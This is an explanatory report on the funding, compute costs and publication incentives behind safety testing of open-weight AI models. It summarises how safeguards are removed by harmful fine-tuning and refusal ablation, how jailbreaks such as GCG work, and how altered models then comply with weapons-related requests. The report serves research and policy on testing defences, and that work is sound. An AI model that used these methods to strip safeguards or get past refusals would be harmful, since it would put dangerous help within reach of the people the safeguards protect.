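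These awards do not prove that reviewers rejected useful audits, because the institute chose its three examples to show the range of the portfolio, and applicants may have proposed few audits. The AI Security Institute's *Our priority research areas* also limits the Alignment Project to risks from misaligned systems, meaning systems that may themselves try to do things their operators do not want. A study of how easily criminals can strip an open-weight model's safeguards would probably belong in the Challenge Fund instead. The Alignment Project is now closed, and the institute says it is unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants.

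Credits also influence the choice of subject in another way, because researchers who have them will look for questions they can study with the service. Tinker suits fine-tuning experiments, which directly test how well safeguards survive. It supports models including Qwen3, Llama-3, DeepSeek-V3.1, GPT-OSS and Kimi-K2, according to Sacra's *Tinker becomes metered model infrastructure*. Customers can download their fine-tuned models, so a grantee could give the exact weights to another team for replication.

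However, these are mostly well-known parent models. A tester who wanted to examine a stranger's altered model from Hugging Face would probably have to pay for computers elsewhere. Credits also cannot be used to pay experts to judge whether an answer about chemistry would help someone make a weapon. If many researchers rely on such grants, they are likely to produce more fine-tuning studies of popular models than studies of the models people actually download.

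Other companies have attached similar preferences to cash grants. In its *teen development research grants* (2026), OpenAI seeks researchers who can produce trustworthy findings whether or not these favor AI providers, but says it may prefer research involving ChatGPT, its own product. A grantee can report honestly on ChatGPT without testing other companies' models.

### The case for funding new work

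Funders have good reasons to prefer new work, since anyone can use a new test on later models, whereas an audit covers only one version. The AI Security Institute tells Challenge Fund applicants that their research could help with its own model testing and inform policy advice. A grantee would develop a test once, and the institute's staff, whom the government already pays, could run it on each important new model.

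Better tests may also need to come before more audits. Casper and colleagues report that researchers have no standard procedure for testing resistance to tampering. Two recent toolkits let testers try a range of attacks, but neither covers all the known ways to alter a model, and the results can change with settings such as the learning rate (how much each training step changes the weights). An auditor using a poor test could approve many weak safeguards. Casper and colleagues also want infrastructure for evaluating thousands of models, which someone would have to pay to build.

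Funders also want to support work that nobody else will fund. The Challenge Fund asks for research that would not happen without its support. One criterion in the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* is whether a market, coordination or incentive failure makes a commercial solution unlikely. A public audit of an open-weight model should do well on this criterion, since the companies that benefit can wait for someone else to pay for it. But the foundation also wants ambitious deliverables that an applicant can complete within a fixed period, and a permanent monitoring service has no end date.

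The argument for funding new methods is strongest when someone is ready to take them over. A university group that develops a cheap test for derivatives has no obvious organization to hand it to, since neither developers nor Hugging Face routinely test how derivatives behave. If the group's grant ends and nobody adopts the test, people who download derivatives gain little from it.

Many experts also see a problem in getting developers to use existing methods. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues wrote *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* partly to inform research funding, with more than 100 contributors from companies, governments and universities. Their priorities for open-weight models include filtering training data, testing before release what happens when someone deliberately retrains a model for harm, and building tools to trace where harmful models came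 from. But they write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that better methods will not be enough unless developers have stronger incentives to use them. For child safety, they consider the science comparatively mature and think the main obstacle is getting methods standardized and adopted.

Casper was also a lead writer of that report, so its agreement with his earlier paper is not independent evidence. But the contributors included people from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, who have less obvious reason to exaggerate the industry's failure to use what it has. If they are right, funders should spend some of their money running good existing tests, even while others still need work.

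### Long-term support for organizations

The lack of grants for routine scrutiny is not explained by a general shortage of philanthropic money. Coefficient Giving reports in *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) that it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and building up the field in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. It expected to commit more than $1 billion in 2026. It does not say how much of this money is for work on open-weight models.

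Some of Coefficient Giving's grants are much larger and longer than those for a typical research project. Epoch AI was in line for a renewal of $68 million over three years, partly for benchmarking models and collecting data. That is more than double what Coefficient Giving had given it in the previous four years. Coefficient Giving's staff also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a technical safety laboratory.

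Philanthropy can therefore pay for nearly continuous monitoring. But Epoch mostly measures what leading models can do, and it had a record of this work before it received the larger grant. Someone who wants to check the safeguards of derivative models every month has to build a similar record without similar support.

Coefficient Giving says staff time is the main limit on its work, which may partly explain its preference for large grants. Its staff could give $68 million to one organization or to about 5,000 projects at $13,400 each. A small application takes less time to review, but nowhere near 5,000 times less. Coefficient Giving explains in its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, that it is moving staff from that call to finding important gaps itself. This may make funding harder to get for an auditor its staff have not noticed.

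In September 2026 Coefficient Giving launched *Project Tailwind*, a call for people to found AI safety institutions. It argues for them with examples from other industries, such as aviation's incident investigators and finance's independent auditors, and says that AI had nothing comparable until recently. A proposal for an organization that audits open-weight models would fit this reasoning well. But Tailwind is for ambitious founders, so it may not suit an engineer who only wants to rerun the same tests on twenty models each quarter.

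Smaller funders are easier to approach, though several also favor new projects. One funder listed in the *ai safety funder bulletin* gives fast grants aimed at new projects and individuals, and another gives $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals, independent researchers and new projects. Foresight Institute's *AI for Science & Safety Nodes* offers money, office space and computing, but gives priority to people who will work in person at its hubs in San Francisco and Berlin.

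### A request for $13,400

The Open Source Model Safety Index (OSMSI) is a small test of whether funders will pay for shared, routine evaluation. Netan Mangal, a research engineer at the UK company Secure Agentics, sought $13,400 for it on Manifund, a site where applicants publish proposals and donors pledge money. Mangal had already received $2,000 in July 2026 from BlueDot Impact, an AI safety training organization.

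Mangal's argument is that companies keep repeating almost the same safety tests in private. This wastes computing and expert time, and leaves nobody with a public record of whether open-weight models are becoming safer. OSMSI would give each model a public "Safety Card" with scores for five things:

- resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards;
- harmful capabilities;
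- resistance to prompt injection, in which someone hides instructions in material that the model reads;
- whether the model's confidence matches its accuracy;
- safety when it acts as an agent.

A sixth score, for how well people can interpret the model's internal workings, would come later because the method needs more work.

Mangal planned to finalize the test framework in the first month and evaluate 10 to 15 models in the next two. A leaderboard would follow in the third or fourth month, along with a pilot study of how fine-tuning weakens some models' safeguards. Mangal also planned to keep some test questions private. Developers may train on public questions, deliberately or by accident, which can raise their models' scores without making the models safer. If a model scored much higher on the public questions than on the private ones, that would suggest this had happened.

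The proposal overstates the gap it would fill. Mangal wrote that existing evaluators such as METR and Apollo Research have worked on leading closed models. But Apollo was one of four organizations that tested Inkling before its release, and Concordia AI already publishes quarterly risk assessments that include open-weight models. Mangal also gave no evidence for the claim that hundreds or thousands of organizations run very similar tests. The better argument for OSMSI is that it would measure the effects of fine-tuning the same way across many models and publish the results.

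OSMSI would be very cheap. Mangal spoke of expanding from one model to more than twenty, which would cost at most $670 per model. For the 10 to 15 models in the schedule, it would be roughly $890 to $1,340 each. Most of the money was for computing, including $8,000 for graphics processors and $2,000 for AI models to grade the answers. The budget has a small error. Its total is $13,400, but its items add up to $14,300, and the $900 difference matches the amount set aside for coffee and Red Bull.

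The price is low partly because Mangal would work for free alongside a full-time job. Paying for half of one engineer's time for four months, at a salary of $120,000 a year, would add $20,000 and more than double the cost. Volunteer work can show that an index is possible, but it is an unreliable way to sustain one that people expect to depend on for years.

In September 2026 Manifund was still inviting pledges for the project and listed no funding outcome. One researcher affiliated with the Foresight Institute had recommended it. Even a final decision would be weak evidence of demand in general, because donors might reject this proposal if they doubt the plan or don't know the applicant, and a single enthusiastic donor could fund all of it.

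The application also shows that credits are poorly suited to this kind of work. The maximum grant from Thinking Machines Lab is nearly four times what Mangal asked for, but Tinker credits would mainly help with the fine-tuning pilot. Mangal could not use them to pay another company to grade answers or host the leaderboard. The application's budget also did not extend beyond the fourth month, although an index meant to show whether models are getting safer needs at least a second round of tests.

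## What does testing a large open model cost, and why do academics study small ones?

Renting enough computers to query a trillion-parameter model for ten hours costs less than $1,000. Retraining all of the model's weights costs several times as much per attempt, and a thorough test takes many attempts. Many academics have only a few graphics processors and no money to rent more, so they tend to study models that fit on that hardware. Only some of their results hold for the largest models.

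### How much memory a test needs

To run at a useful speed, a model has to fit in the memory of its graphics processors. The memory needed for its weights is the number of parameters multiplied by the bytes per parameter. At two bytes (16 bits) per parameter, a model with 8 billion parameters needs 16 gigabytes (GB) and fits on one processor with 80 GB of memory. A model with 1 trillion parameters needs 2,000 GB, which fills 25 such processors. Running it takes more than 25, because the processors also need memory for the text the model is handling.

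Some open models are already this large. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) mentions a trillion-parameter open model from Z.ai, whose staff helped write the framework. Many of the largest models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their weights for each token. This saves computation but little memory, because the next token may use different weights.

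Full fine-tuning, which can change every weight, typically takes about 16 bytes of memory per parameter. Two bytes hold the weight and two hold the gradient, which indicates how to change it. The other twelve hold a more precise copy of the weight and two running averages that steady the training. At that rate, an 8-billion-parameter model needs 128 GB, which takes two processors, and a trillion-parameter model needs 16,000 GB, which takes 200 processors.

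Testers have two common ways to reduce these numbers. One is to quantize the model. At 4 bits per weight, a trillion parameters take up 500 GB and fit on seven processors. But quantizing can impair safeguards, so a tester who finds a fault in the quantized version cannot be sure that the original has it too. The quantized version is still the right one to test if most people use it.

The other is low-rank fine-tuning, which keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small adapter. Suppose a weight matrix W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, or about 16.8 million weights. The tester trains two thin matrices, B with 64 columns and A with 64 rows, and uses W + BA in place of W. Together, B and A have about 524,000 weights, or about 3% as many as W. Testers often adapt only some of a model's matrices, so the share for the whole model can be lower. If it is 1%, fine-tuning a trillion-parameter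 model takes about 2,160 GB of memory, or 27 processors instead of 200.

A low-rank test is more informative when the safeguards fail than when they hold. If a cheap adapter removes the safeguards, nobody needs to pay for full fine-tuning to show that they are weak. Safeguards that survive the test might still fail against an attacker who can change every weight.

### What one test costs

In mid-October 2026, customers were paying $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, an Nvidia processor with 80 GB of memory, according to an index of transactions in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The median advertised price was $3.53. The table uses the transaction price and assumes each job takes ten hours, including setup. Each job uses the fewest processors that provide the memory calculated above.

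| Job | Processors for 8 billion parameters | Rent for ten hours | Processors for 1 trillion parameters | Rent for ten hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model at 16 bits | 1 | $27 | 25 | $685 |
| Running the model at 4 bits | 1 | $27 | 7 | $192 |
| Low-rank fine-tuning at 16 bits | 1 | $27 | 27 | $740 |
| Full fine-tuning | 2 | $55 | 200 | $5,480 |

Large processors usually come in servers of eight, so a tester who needs 25 would probably rent 32, for $877. Older A100 processors, which also have 80 GB of memory, are slower but cost about half as much. The rental firm Massed Compute listed them at $1.35 an hour in October, according to *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri* (Mills, 2026). Newer processors are far more expensive. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) put the B200 at $9.52 an hour in late November.

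Ten hours is plenty for a simple behavioral test. A model giving 500-token answers to 1,000 questions would finish in about an hour and a half, even at a slow 100 tokens a second. The tester also has to pay for grading and for someone who can get a model running across several servers. The processors alone cost at least $685, slightly more than the $670 per model that Mangal's proposed safety index would have in total.

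Someone who only wants to prompt an unmodified model may not need to rent processors. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) points out that companies hosting open-weight models sell the models' outputs cheaply. But the results then depend on the host's setup. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (2026) describes an earlier study of about 700,000 replies from 15 models, in which a DeepSeek model that the researchers ran themselves behaved differently from the hosted version.

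A fine-tuning test costs more because its result can depend on settings such as the learning rate, so a careful tester makes many attempts. Twenty ten-hour attempts would cost about $1,100 with full fine-tuning of the 8-billion-parameter model. For the trillion-parameter model, they would cost about $14,800 with low-rank fine-tuning and about $110,000 with full fine-tuning. The latter is more than twice the largest credit grant from Thinking Machines Lab. A skilled team might need much less than ten hours per attempt, but full fine-tuning of the trillion-parameter model would still cost $548 an hour on 200 processors.

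### What academics have to work with

*$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal, Yun and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 50 academic AI researchers at 35 institutions in April 2024. A typical respondent could use four graphics processors for days at a time. Most (85%) had no budget for renting computers, and 41% said their institution's cluster could not spread one job over several machines. One respondent called the lack of connections between machines "a bummer for fitting any greater than 7B-parameter models". The survey was small and spread by word of mouth and social media, so these percentages are rough.

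Four 80 GB processors have 320 GB of memory in total. Leaving aside working memory, they can run a model of up to 160 billion parameters at 16 bits, or fully fine-tune one of up to 20 billion. They cannot hold a trillion-parameter model even at 4 bits. Many academics have processors with less memory. A professor at an American liberal arts college had a desktop computer with four 24 GB RTX 3090s. Their combined 96 GB can fully fine-tune a model of up to 6 billion parameters, which helps explain why so many papers use models of about that size.

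Larger studies of published papers give similar figures. *The Role of Computing Resources in Publishing Foundation Model Research* (Hao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) found that accepted papers on large general-purpose models from 2022 to 2024 used a median of four processors. Security papers had a lower median, but the difference was not statistically significant. Few papers disclose their hardware, and those that do may understate it. For 140 papers, the team had both the published processor count and the first author's own count. The first author's count was higher for 46% of them, sometimes because the paper left out experiments.

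*More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* (Chen, Bao and colleagues, 2026) examined 13,921 papers from three leading conferences on language processing. Of the 2025 papers that reported how many processors they used, 36% used one or two and only 12% used nine or more. Academics had newer processors than in 2020, but most still used no more than would fit in one server.

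Studying small models may not hurt academics' careers much. In the same study, the fifth of papers with the most powerful hardware had more than 80% of the total computing capacity but at most 32% of the citations. After adjusting for topic and other factors, ten times as much capacity was associated with a rise of only 3.5 percentile points in citations. A researcher who wants to be cited therefore has little reason to struggle with a trillion-parameter model if an 8-billion-parameter one is enough.

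An earlier survey of US researchers also suggests that a lack of processors is only part of the explanation. In *Resource Democratization*, Gelles, Kinoshita and colleagues asked whether computing was what held AI research back. In CSET's report on the survey, more respondents chose grant funding than computing as a government resource they would find useful, and those who already used the most computing worried most about not having enough. The others may have chosen questions that suited their hardware, in which case they would not report a shortage of the processors needed to test a very large model, because they had never planned to test one.

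Access also varies widely between universities. Harvard's Kempner Institute has about 1,100 graphics processors, and the university may spend $25 million on a second cluster of similar size, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Harvard Weighs $25 Million Investment to Double University-Wide AI Computing Capacity* (2026). At a shared cluster in northern England, the newer processors are oversubscribed, and in *More Access to GPUs for Manchester Researchers* (2026) the University of Manchester encourages staff to use the older V100s, which Nvidia introduced in 2017. Australian institutions averaged 355 graphics processors per 1,000 active research computing users, according to *Institutional Research Computing Capabilities in Australia* (2025). At that average, the 25 processors needed to run a trillion-parameter model equal the share of about 70 users.

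Besiroglu and colleagues warned in *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (2024) that purely academic teams were becoming rarer in research that needs a lot of computing, and that influential models might receive less scrutiny as a result. Industry produced nearly 90% of notable models in 2024 and academia produced none, according to an Epoch AI count cited by Allen and Taufer in *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026). But to test a model whose weights are open, academics need only enough computing to run or alter it, which is far less than it took to train.

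### Which models the papers use

Academic studies concentrate on a few model families. Hao and colleagues found that researchers used Meta's Llama models most often. *Modelpedia* (2026), an automated catalog of published findings about AI models, contains 1,026 findings from two years of ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. Most are about language models or models that also handle images, and the Llama, GPT and Mistral families are especially common. Neither study sorts safety papers by the size of the models they test, so the bias toward small models is hard to measure.

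Individual safety papers do study small models, though. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) covers six families of models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* (2026) compares models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

Academics have reasons besides a lack of hardware to study small models. *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks* chose them because universities and small companies run them on their own computers, so their faults matter whether or not larger models share them. Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, add that nobody yet knows how to make even a 7-billion-parameter model robust, so academics can make progress without larger ones. But they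 expect running costs to discourage many researchers from checking other teams' defenses. Outsiders broke more than 50 published defenses in earlier research on image classifiers, and Schwinn and colleagues doubt that the same will happen with language models.

### What small models reveal about large ones

In *The Safety Gap Toolkit* (2025), Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested how the effects of removing safeguards change with model size. They used five sizes of Llama-3, from 1 billion to 405 billion parameters, and five of Qwen-2.5, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion. In one of their attacks, they fine-tuned each model on 51 harmful requests paired with helpful answers.

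They measured each model's knowledge with multiple-choice questions related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They also asked each model openly harmful questions and had another AI model judge whether it complied. Multiplying accuracy by the compliance rate gives a score for "effective dangerous capabilities". The largest Llama, for example, answered 85% of the biology questions correctly and, after the attack, complied with 80% of harmful biology requests, for a score of 0.68. The safety gap is the difference between a model's scores before and after its safeguards are removed. The table shows the biology results, with scores calculated from the published percentages and gaps calculated before rounding.

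| Model | Score before | Score after harmful fine-tuning | Safety gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2, 1 billion | 0.01 | 0.33 | 0.32 |
| Llama-3.2, 3 billion | 0.02 | 0.47 | 0.45 |
| Llama-3.1, 8 billion | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.53 |
| Llama-3.3, 70 billion | 0.15 | 0.64 | 0.49 |
| Llama-3.1, 405 billion | 0.03 | 0.68 | 0.65 |
| Qwen-2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.38 | 0.23 | −0.15 |
| Qwen-2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.03 |
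| Qwen-2.5, 7 billion | 0.32 | 0.74 | 0.41 |
| Qwen-2.5, 32 billion | 0.16 | 0.78 | 0.62 |
| Qwen-2.5, 72 billion | 0.18 | 0.77 | 0.60 |

Dombrowski and colleagues concluded that the gap widens with size, which is true overall but has exceptions. The 70-billion-parameter Llama had a smaller gap than the 8-billion one because it complied with 18% of harmful biology requests before the attack. In the Qwen family, much of the widening came from better safeguards in the larger models. Before the attack, the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen complied with 75% of the requests, so it had few safeguards to lose, while the 72-billion one complied with 21%.

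In the Llama family, the score after fine-tuning rose with every increase in model size, but this rise probably understates the growth in danger. Random guessing among four choices would get about a quarter of the questions right. After correcting for guessing, the largest Llama's score after fine-tuning is about 2.6 times the smallest's, rather than twice. Even the corrected score is only a proxy for danger, because answering multiple-choice questions is much easier than helping someone make a weapon.

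A researcher who tested only the 1-billion-parameter Llama would have found that a few dozen examples can undo its safeguards, as was also true of the larger Llamas. But they would have underestimated how much information an altered large model can give, and overestimated how much fine-tuning damages its other abilities. On harmless trivia questions, the smallest Llama's quality score fell from 80% to 58%, while the largest Llama's fell only from 97% to 92%.

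The largest model was also hard to fit on the team's hardware. At 16 bits, 405 billion parameters take up 810 GB, but a server with eight H100s has 640 GB of GPU memory. The team compressed the model to 8 bits and wrote separate code to fine-tune it. They could not produce a good version with their other main method, refusal ablation, which edits the weights to remove an internal signal associated with refusing. They used low-rank fine-tuning throughout, so their results do not cover attacks that retrain every weight.

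Evidence is mixed on whether larger models better resist jailbreaks, which leave the weights unchanged. *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* notes that HarmBench, a benchmark, showed no link between size and robustness within model families of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and contrasts this with a study of 63 small models. In one family in that study, a 1.6-billion-parameter model was about four times easier to attack with direct requests than a 12-billion-parameter one.

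The model family can matter more than size. In *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026), attacks succeeded 62% of the time on the 7-billion-parameter Mistral but 31% on a 3-billion-parameter Llama. *How Few-shot Demonstrations Affect Prompt-based Defenses Against LLM Jailbreak Attacks* reports that Llama-2-7B-Chat responded safely to 87% of jailbreak attempts and the similarly sized Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to 35%, although both were safe at least 94% of the time without a jailbreak. One small model's failure rate is therefore a poor predictor of another's, let alone a much larger model's. Large mixture-of-experts models may differ further, because their safety behavior seems to depend on a few experts, components that most small models lack.

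Some methods carry over from small models to large ones. Refusal ablation raised compliance with harmful biology requests to 67% in the smallest Llama, 98% in the 8-billion-parameter one and 99% in Llama-3.3 70B. Schwinn and colleagues recount that in 2023 Zou and colleagues developed jailbreaks on open models that also worked on the largest closed ones, though developers later made some of those models resistant. *Position* (2025), which argues that leading developers should release small versions of their models for research, also points to interpretability tools that find similar internal features in models of different sizes. In these cases, researchers could develop a method cheaply on small models, but they still had to test it on a large one to learn how well it worked there.

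### Sharing computers and results

Public computing programs can give academics the processors for that last step. In the United States, the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR) supported about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half years, according to Allen and Taufer. In September 2026, the National Science Foundation awarded $35 million for a center to run a permanent version. But funding for ACCESS, an older program that allocates time on shared computers, is due to end in 2027. Time on shared computers also does not automatically go to the researchers with the fewest resources. From 2014 to 2023, researchers at the most research-intensive universities used about three-quarters of the computing time on national systems.

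*The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs* (Salmon, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Research Resource began with £250 million and two supercomputers, and that 43 universities have used it for 414 projects. It is also open to small and medium-sized companies, according to the OECD's *AI Research Resource (AIRR)* (2026). The machines initially had enough capacity, but an evaluation for the government found early signs of a shortage as start-ups gained access. The government plans to expand the program at least twentyfold by 2030. Another government-commissioned report forecasts that overall demand for AI computing will grow about thirtyfold by 2031, so the expansion may not end the shortage.

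Two-fifths of the program's users told the evaluators that access had led to new products, services or other innovations. If ministers judge the program by such results, they may see repeating a standard test on each new model as a poor use of processors. Public computing could then lower the cost of scrutiny but, like grants, still favor new work. In Australia, demand from AI research has overstretched the country's supercomputers and forced some researchers to use private facilities that may not suit their needs, according to Times Higher Education's *Access to supercomputers under more pressure as AI boosts demand* (2026).

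One organization can also load a large model and let many researchers use it. The National Deep Inference Fabric in the United States and the European Deep Inference Fabric do this for widely used open models. Researchers can examine a model's internal workings for free, without finding 25 processors of their own. Hosted fine-tuning services such as Tinker do something similar for training, but researchers can't test full fine-tuning on a service that offers only low-rank fine-tuning.

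Researchers could also avoid paying for the same test twice by sharing results. *Modelpedia* argues that observations about a model often get lost because they end up in an appendix or are too minor for their own paper, and proposes a public catalog where researchers could find and cite them. The catalog does not check whether a finding is correct. Schwinn and colleagues call for public leaderboards with standard tests, because two teams can get different results from the same model and attack if they use different quantization, software or prompt formats. So a shared result can replace a new test only if the first team recorded those details and the second plans to use the model in the same way.

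## Why do conferences favor new attacks over audits and defenses?

Researchers in AI and computer security publish much of their best work at conferences, where reviewers look for new results. A working attack on a model is one of the easiest new results to produce. By one count, security venues publish about twice as many papers on attacks as on defenses, while the leading machine learning conferences publish slightly more on defenses. Audits and replications are harder to publish than either because they check what people already believe. A major security conference has just stopped inviting replications.

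### Counting attacks and defenses

In *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research*, Zhang (2026) labeled the papers cited in 16 reviews of AI security and privacy research by their main contribution. An attack paper finds, improves or evaluates a way to exploit a weakness. A defense paper prevents, detects or limits such exploits, or proves that they cannot succeed. After removing duplicates, Zhang had 644 attack papers and 518 defense papers, or 1.24 attack papers per defense paper.

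The balance between attacks and defenses depends on where the papers appeared. Security venues published 189 of the attacks and 90 of the defenses, a ratio of 2.10 attacks per defense. AI venues published 332 and 297, a ratio of 1.12. All four major security conferences leaned toward attacks, with ratios from 1.95 at ACM CCS to 3.50 at USENIX Security. NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the leading general conferences on machine learning, had ratios of 0.82, 0.84 and 0.95. Computer vision conferences leaned furthest toward attacks, with ratios of 4.64 at CVPR, 10 at ICCV and 17 at ECCV, though the last two probably rest on very few defense papers. The remaining 254 papers, from preprints and other venues, split almost evenly into 123 attacks and 131 defenses.

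These figures may reflect what authors submit rather than what reviewers prefer. If authors send security conferences two attack papers for every defense paper, and reviewers accept the same share of each, the published ratio will be two to one. Authors may also send new attacks to USENIX Security and new ways of training robust models to NeurIPS. Acceptance rates for each kind of paper would distinguish these explanations, but Zhang counted only papers that other researchers had cited.

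### How well the count holds up

Zhang's appendix gives the numbers for each review, so a reader can see how much the result depends on a few of them.

| Papers counted | Attacks | Defenses | Attacks per defense |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 reviews, duplicates removed | 644 | 518 | 1.24 |
| 16 reviews, duplicates included | 787 | 563 | 1.40 |
| The same, without Suya and colleagues' review | 615 | 558 | 1.10 |
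| The same, without Li and colleagues' review | 768 | 401 | 1.92 |
| The same, without either | 596 | 396 | 1.51 |
| 15 further surveys, added together | 627 | 374 | 1.68 |
| Those 15 and one that Zhang's average leaves out | 641 | 442 | 1.45 |
| The four surveys on language models | 156 | 86 | 1.81 |

Attacks outnumber defenses in every row, but the size of the gap is uncertain. Suya and colleagues reviewed black-box attacks, in which the attacker can query a model but not look inside it, and cited 172 attacks and 5 defenses. Li and colleagues reviewed certified robustness, which uses mathematical proofs to rule out certain attacks, and cited 19 attacks and 162 defenses. Such lopsided ratios are unsurprising given the reviews' subjects, but they mean that a different choice of 16 reviews could have given a noticeably different total. The median review, which is less sensitive to these extremes,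 cites 1.8 attacks per defense. Twelve of the 16 reviews cite more attacks than defenses, one more than Zhang's text reports.

Duplicates made up 18% of the attack citations but 8% of the defense citations. The reviews apparently share a set of well-known attacks, while each cites more defenses that the others don't.

Some labels are also debatable. Zhang classed tools for defeating facial recognition as attacks because they make a recognition system fail, but people may use them to protect themselves from surveillance. Swapping the labels in the one review on that subject would lower the ratio with duplicates from 1.40 to 1.26.

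For the additional surveys, Zhang reports an average of 2.15 attacks per defense, which probably overstates the imbalance. The text refers to 21 surveys, but the appendix lists 24, and the average covers only 15. It omits a survey on machine unlearning (making a model forget some of its training data) that has 14 attack papers and 68 defense papers. Averaging the ratios also inflates the figure. If one survey has twice as many attacks as defenses and another has twice as many defenses as attacks, their ratios of 2 and 0.5 average 1.25, even though the two surveys balance. Together, the 15 surveys have 1.68 attack papers per defense paper, or 1.45 with the unlearning survey included.

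The four surveys on language models are the most relevant to open-weight models. Together they cover 1.81 attacks per defense, but the ratio in individual surveys ranges from 0.81 to 5.13.

None of these numbers measures how much conferences neglect audits. Zhang put benchmarks, datasets and surveys in an "Other" category and left it out of the analysis. Audits and replications had no category of their own, and a paper that re-evaluated a known attack would have counted as an attack. Evidence about audits has to come from other sources, such as conferences' instructions to reviewers.

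### Why an attack is easier to prove

An attack paper needs one example of failure, while a defense paper has to show that no example exists, or at least that examples are hard to find. Schwinn and colleagues express this as a formula. Let f(x) be a model's output for an input x, and let d measure how different two outputs are. The worst an attacker can do is

δ*(x) = max d(f(x), f(x′)),

where the maximum is over every altered input x′ that the attacker is allowed to use. An attacker who finds any harmful x′ has shown that δ* is at least that large. A defender needs an upper limit on δ*, which covers all the inputs that nobody has tried. Calculating δ* exactly is NP-hard in most practical cases, meaning that no known method does it quickly for large problems. Proofs of an upper limit exist for small models, but most of these methods don't scale up.

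Most defense papers report that a defense survived a list of attacks. This is harder than finding a new attack, because an attacker needs only one success. If a researcher tries 20 unrelated ideas for an attack, each with a 10% chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If a defense has a 95% chance of stopping each of 20 unrelated attacks, the chance that it stops them all is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. Real attacks resemble one another, so the exact figures would differ.

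Zhang describes several further advantages for attackers. New models and interfaces keep appearing, and showing that a known technique works on one of them can be enough for a paper. Attackers can also choose favorable conditions. Gradient inversion, for example, reconstructs private training examples from the updates that a model sends during training. It often works best when each update comes from a single example, which is unusual in practice. Readers expect a defense to work in more realistic conditions, across many models, and without making the model slower or less useful. A defense against one threat can also weaken protection against another, so careful researchers have to test for that.

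An attack paper can also keep its reputation for discovering a basic weakness after the attack stops working, whereas a defense paper loses its main claim once someone breaks the defense.

Defenses can also cost more to develop than attacks. University groups can steal a neural network by measuring a chip's physical emissions with fairly accessible laboratory equipment, but preventing this may require redesigning the chip, which they can rarely do. Companies that build defenses have little reason to publish the details, so the academic literature may also contain fewer defenses than are in use.

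NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR have slightly more defenses than attacks, so these advantages cannot be the whole explanation. Their reviewers may be more open to defenses, as Zhang suggests, but they may also have been too easily convinced. Researchers broke dozens of published defenses for image classifiers, often with standard attacks that already existed when the defenses appeared, according to Schwinn and colleagues. Zhang argues that defenses face a stricter standard than attacks. Readers may expect more of defenses, but reviewers at machine learning conferences evidently did not always enforce that standard, and a high share of defense papers does not necessarily mean good protection.

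### Does a young field need more attacks?

An emphasis on attacks may suit a field that is still learning how its systems fail. Researchers cannot defend against a weakness that nobody has found, and a premature defense may protect against the wrong thing and give users false confidence. Researchers working on certified robustness, for example, needed earlier attacks to define what their proofs should rule out. Attack research can also correct exaggerated fears. Zhang cites a review by Du and colleagues that found some methods of recovering private data from training updates to be less dangerous than earlier papers had suggested.

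Zhang accepts this argument for some subjects but not for the whole field. Researchers have spent years classifying attacks that make models misread images, reveal whether a record was in the training data, or copy a model by querying it. Zhang argues that in these areas another attack may be worth less than a better defense. Zhang also notes that the gap between attacks and defenses opened around 2016 and widened from 2017 to 2022, though it should have narrowed as the field matured. The gap appears to shrink after 2022, but reviews take time to cite new work, so the figures for the latest years are unreliable.

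The widening gap is weaker evidence than it seems, because AI security kept gaining new subjects during those years. If research on each subject begins with attacks and later turns to defenses, the total can still consist mostly of attacks even as work on every subject shifts toward defenses. Zhang recorded the year of each cited paper, so someone could test this by comparing subjects at the same age.

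Researchers also have a particular reason to keep working on attacks against language models. Schwinn and colleagues reported in 2025 that automated attacks were still less effective than skilled people, and often failed even against models with no special defense. One team reached success rates near 100% by combining human-written prompts with automated optimization. A defense tested only with weak automated attacks will look stronger than it is, so better standard attacks would make defense papers more reliable.

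The argument that attack papers reveal unknown weaknesses is weaker for open-weight models' safeguards, since researchers already know that enough fine-tuning can remove them. Another attack paper has to add something more specific, such as a measure of how hard the safeguards are to remove or a defense that makes removal harder.

### The argument against more jailbreak papers

*Do not write that jailbreak paper* (2025), an essay by the researcher Javier Rando, argues that many attack papers add nothing. Rando compares jailbreak research to the contests on ImageNet, an image-recognition benchmark on which teams competed for small gains in accuracy. He says a typical jailbreak paper takes models already known to be vulnerable to one method and shows that a variation succeeds 5% more often. Many such papers simply put a harmful request into a different fictional story.

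Rando sees jailbreaks as tools for evaluating safeguards, and by that measure the newer ones have contributed little. Researchers still test robustness with the original GCG, which automatically searches for a string of text that, when added to a request, makes a model comply. They seldom use its slightly improved successors.

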